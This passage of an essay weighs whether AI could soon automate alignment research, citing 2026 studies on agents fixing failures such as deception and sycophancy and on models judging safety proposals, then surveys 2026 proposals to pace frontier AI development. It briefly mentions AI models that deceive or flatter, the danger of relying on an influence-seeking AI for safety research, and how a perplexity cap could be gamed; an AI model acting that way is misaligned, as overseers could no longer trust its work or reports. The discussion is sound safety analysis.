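Today, the best argument for waiting is that AI may soon do the research itself, an argument that hardly came up in 2017. If AI made research ten times cheaper within five years, the donor's 128 units of savings would buy as much research as 1,280 units do now. Early work would then have to be almost 13 times as useful to be worth doing first.

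There is some evidence for this. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. But people had already identified these failures and found ways to measure them, so an agent could try many remedies and see which scored best. An agent couldn't do this for a failure nobody had noticed.

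AI seems much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is only just distinguishable from luck. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

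People who expect AI to take over this research should therefore spend their own time on what it does badly, such as finding new failures, deciding how to measure them and choosing between proposals. They also need to be able to check the results, because relying on an influence-seeking AI for safety research would be dangerous. The period in which AI is good enough to help but not yet dangerous could be short. If the AI Futures Project is right, it might last only a year or so, which isn't long enough to train many people to supervise the work.

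### Slowing down to gain time

Several proposals from 2026 would lengthen that period. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call.

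Amodei set out the details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

Over five generations of models, such waits would total 10 to 15 months. That time would be useful for testing each model and fixing the problems found, but too short for a ten-year study or for rebuilding a country's institutions.

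Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested a different rule on 30 November. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit while making its models stronger through more reinforcement learning.

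The companies that would write these rules also stand to gain if the rules keep out new competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. In 2022, Hanson raised a different objection, that people who fear losing today's culture and values should try to slow change in general, because big changes can happen without AI. His argument applies to people who dislike change itself, but not to those who want time to fix a specific fault in one kind of machine.

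Rules that bound only American companies might give Chinese companies the lead. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a plan is needed and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. Treaties take years regardless of budget, so governments that want to be able to slow AI down in 2028 would have to start negotiating before they know whether a slowdown will be needed.
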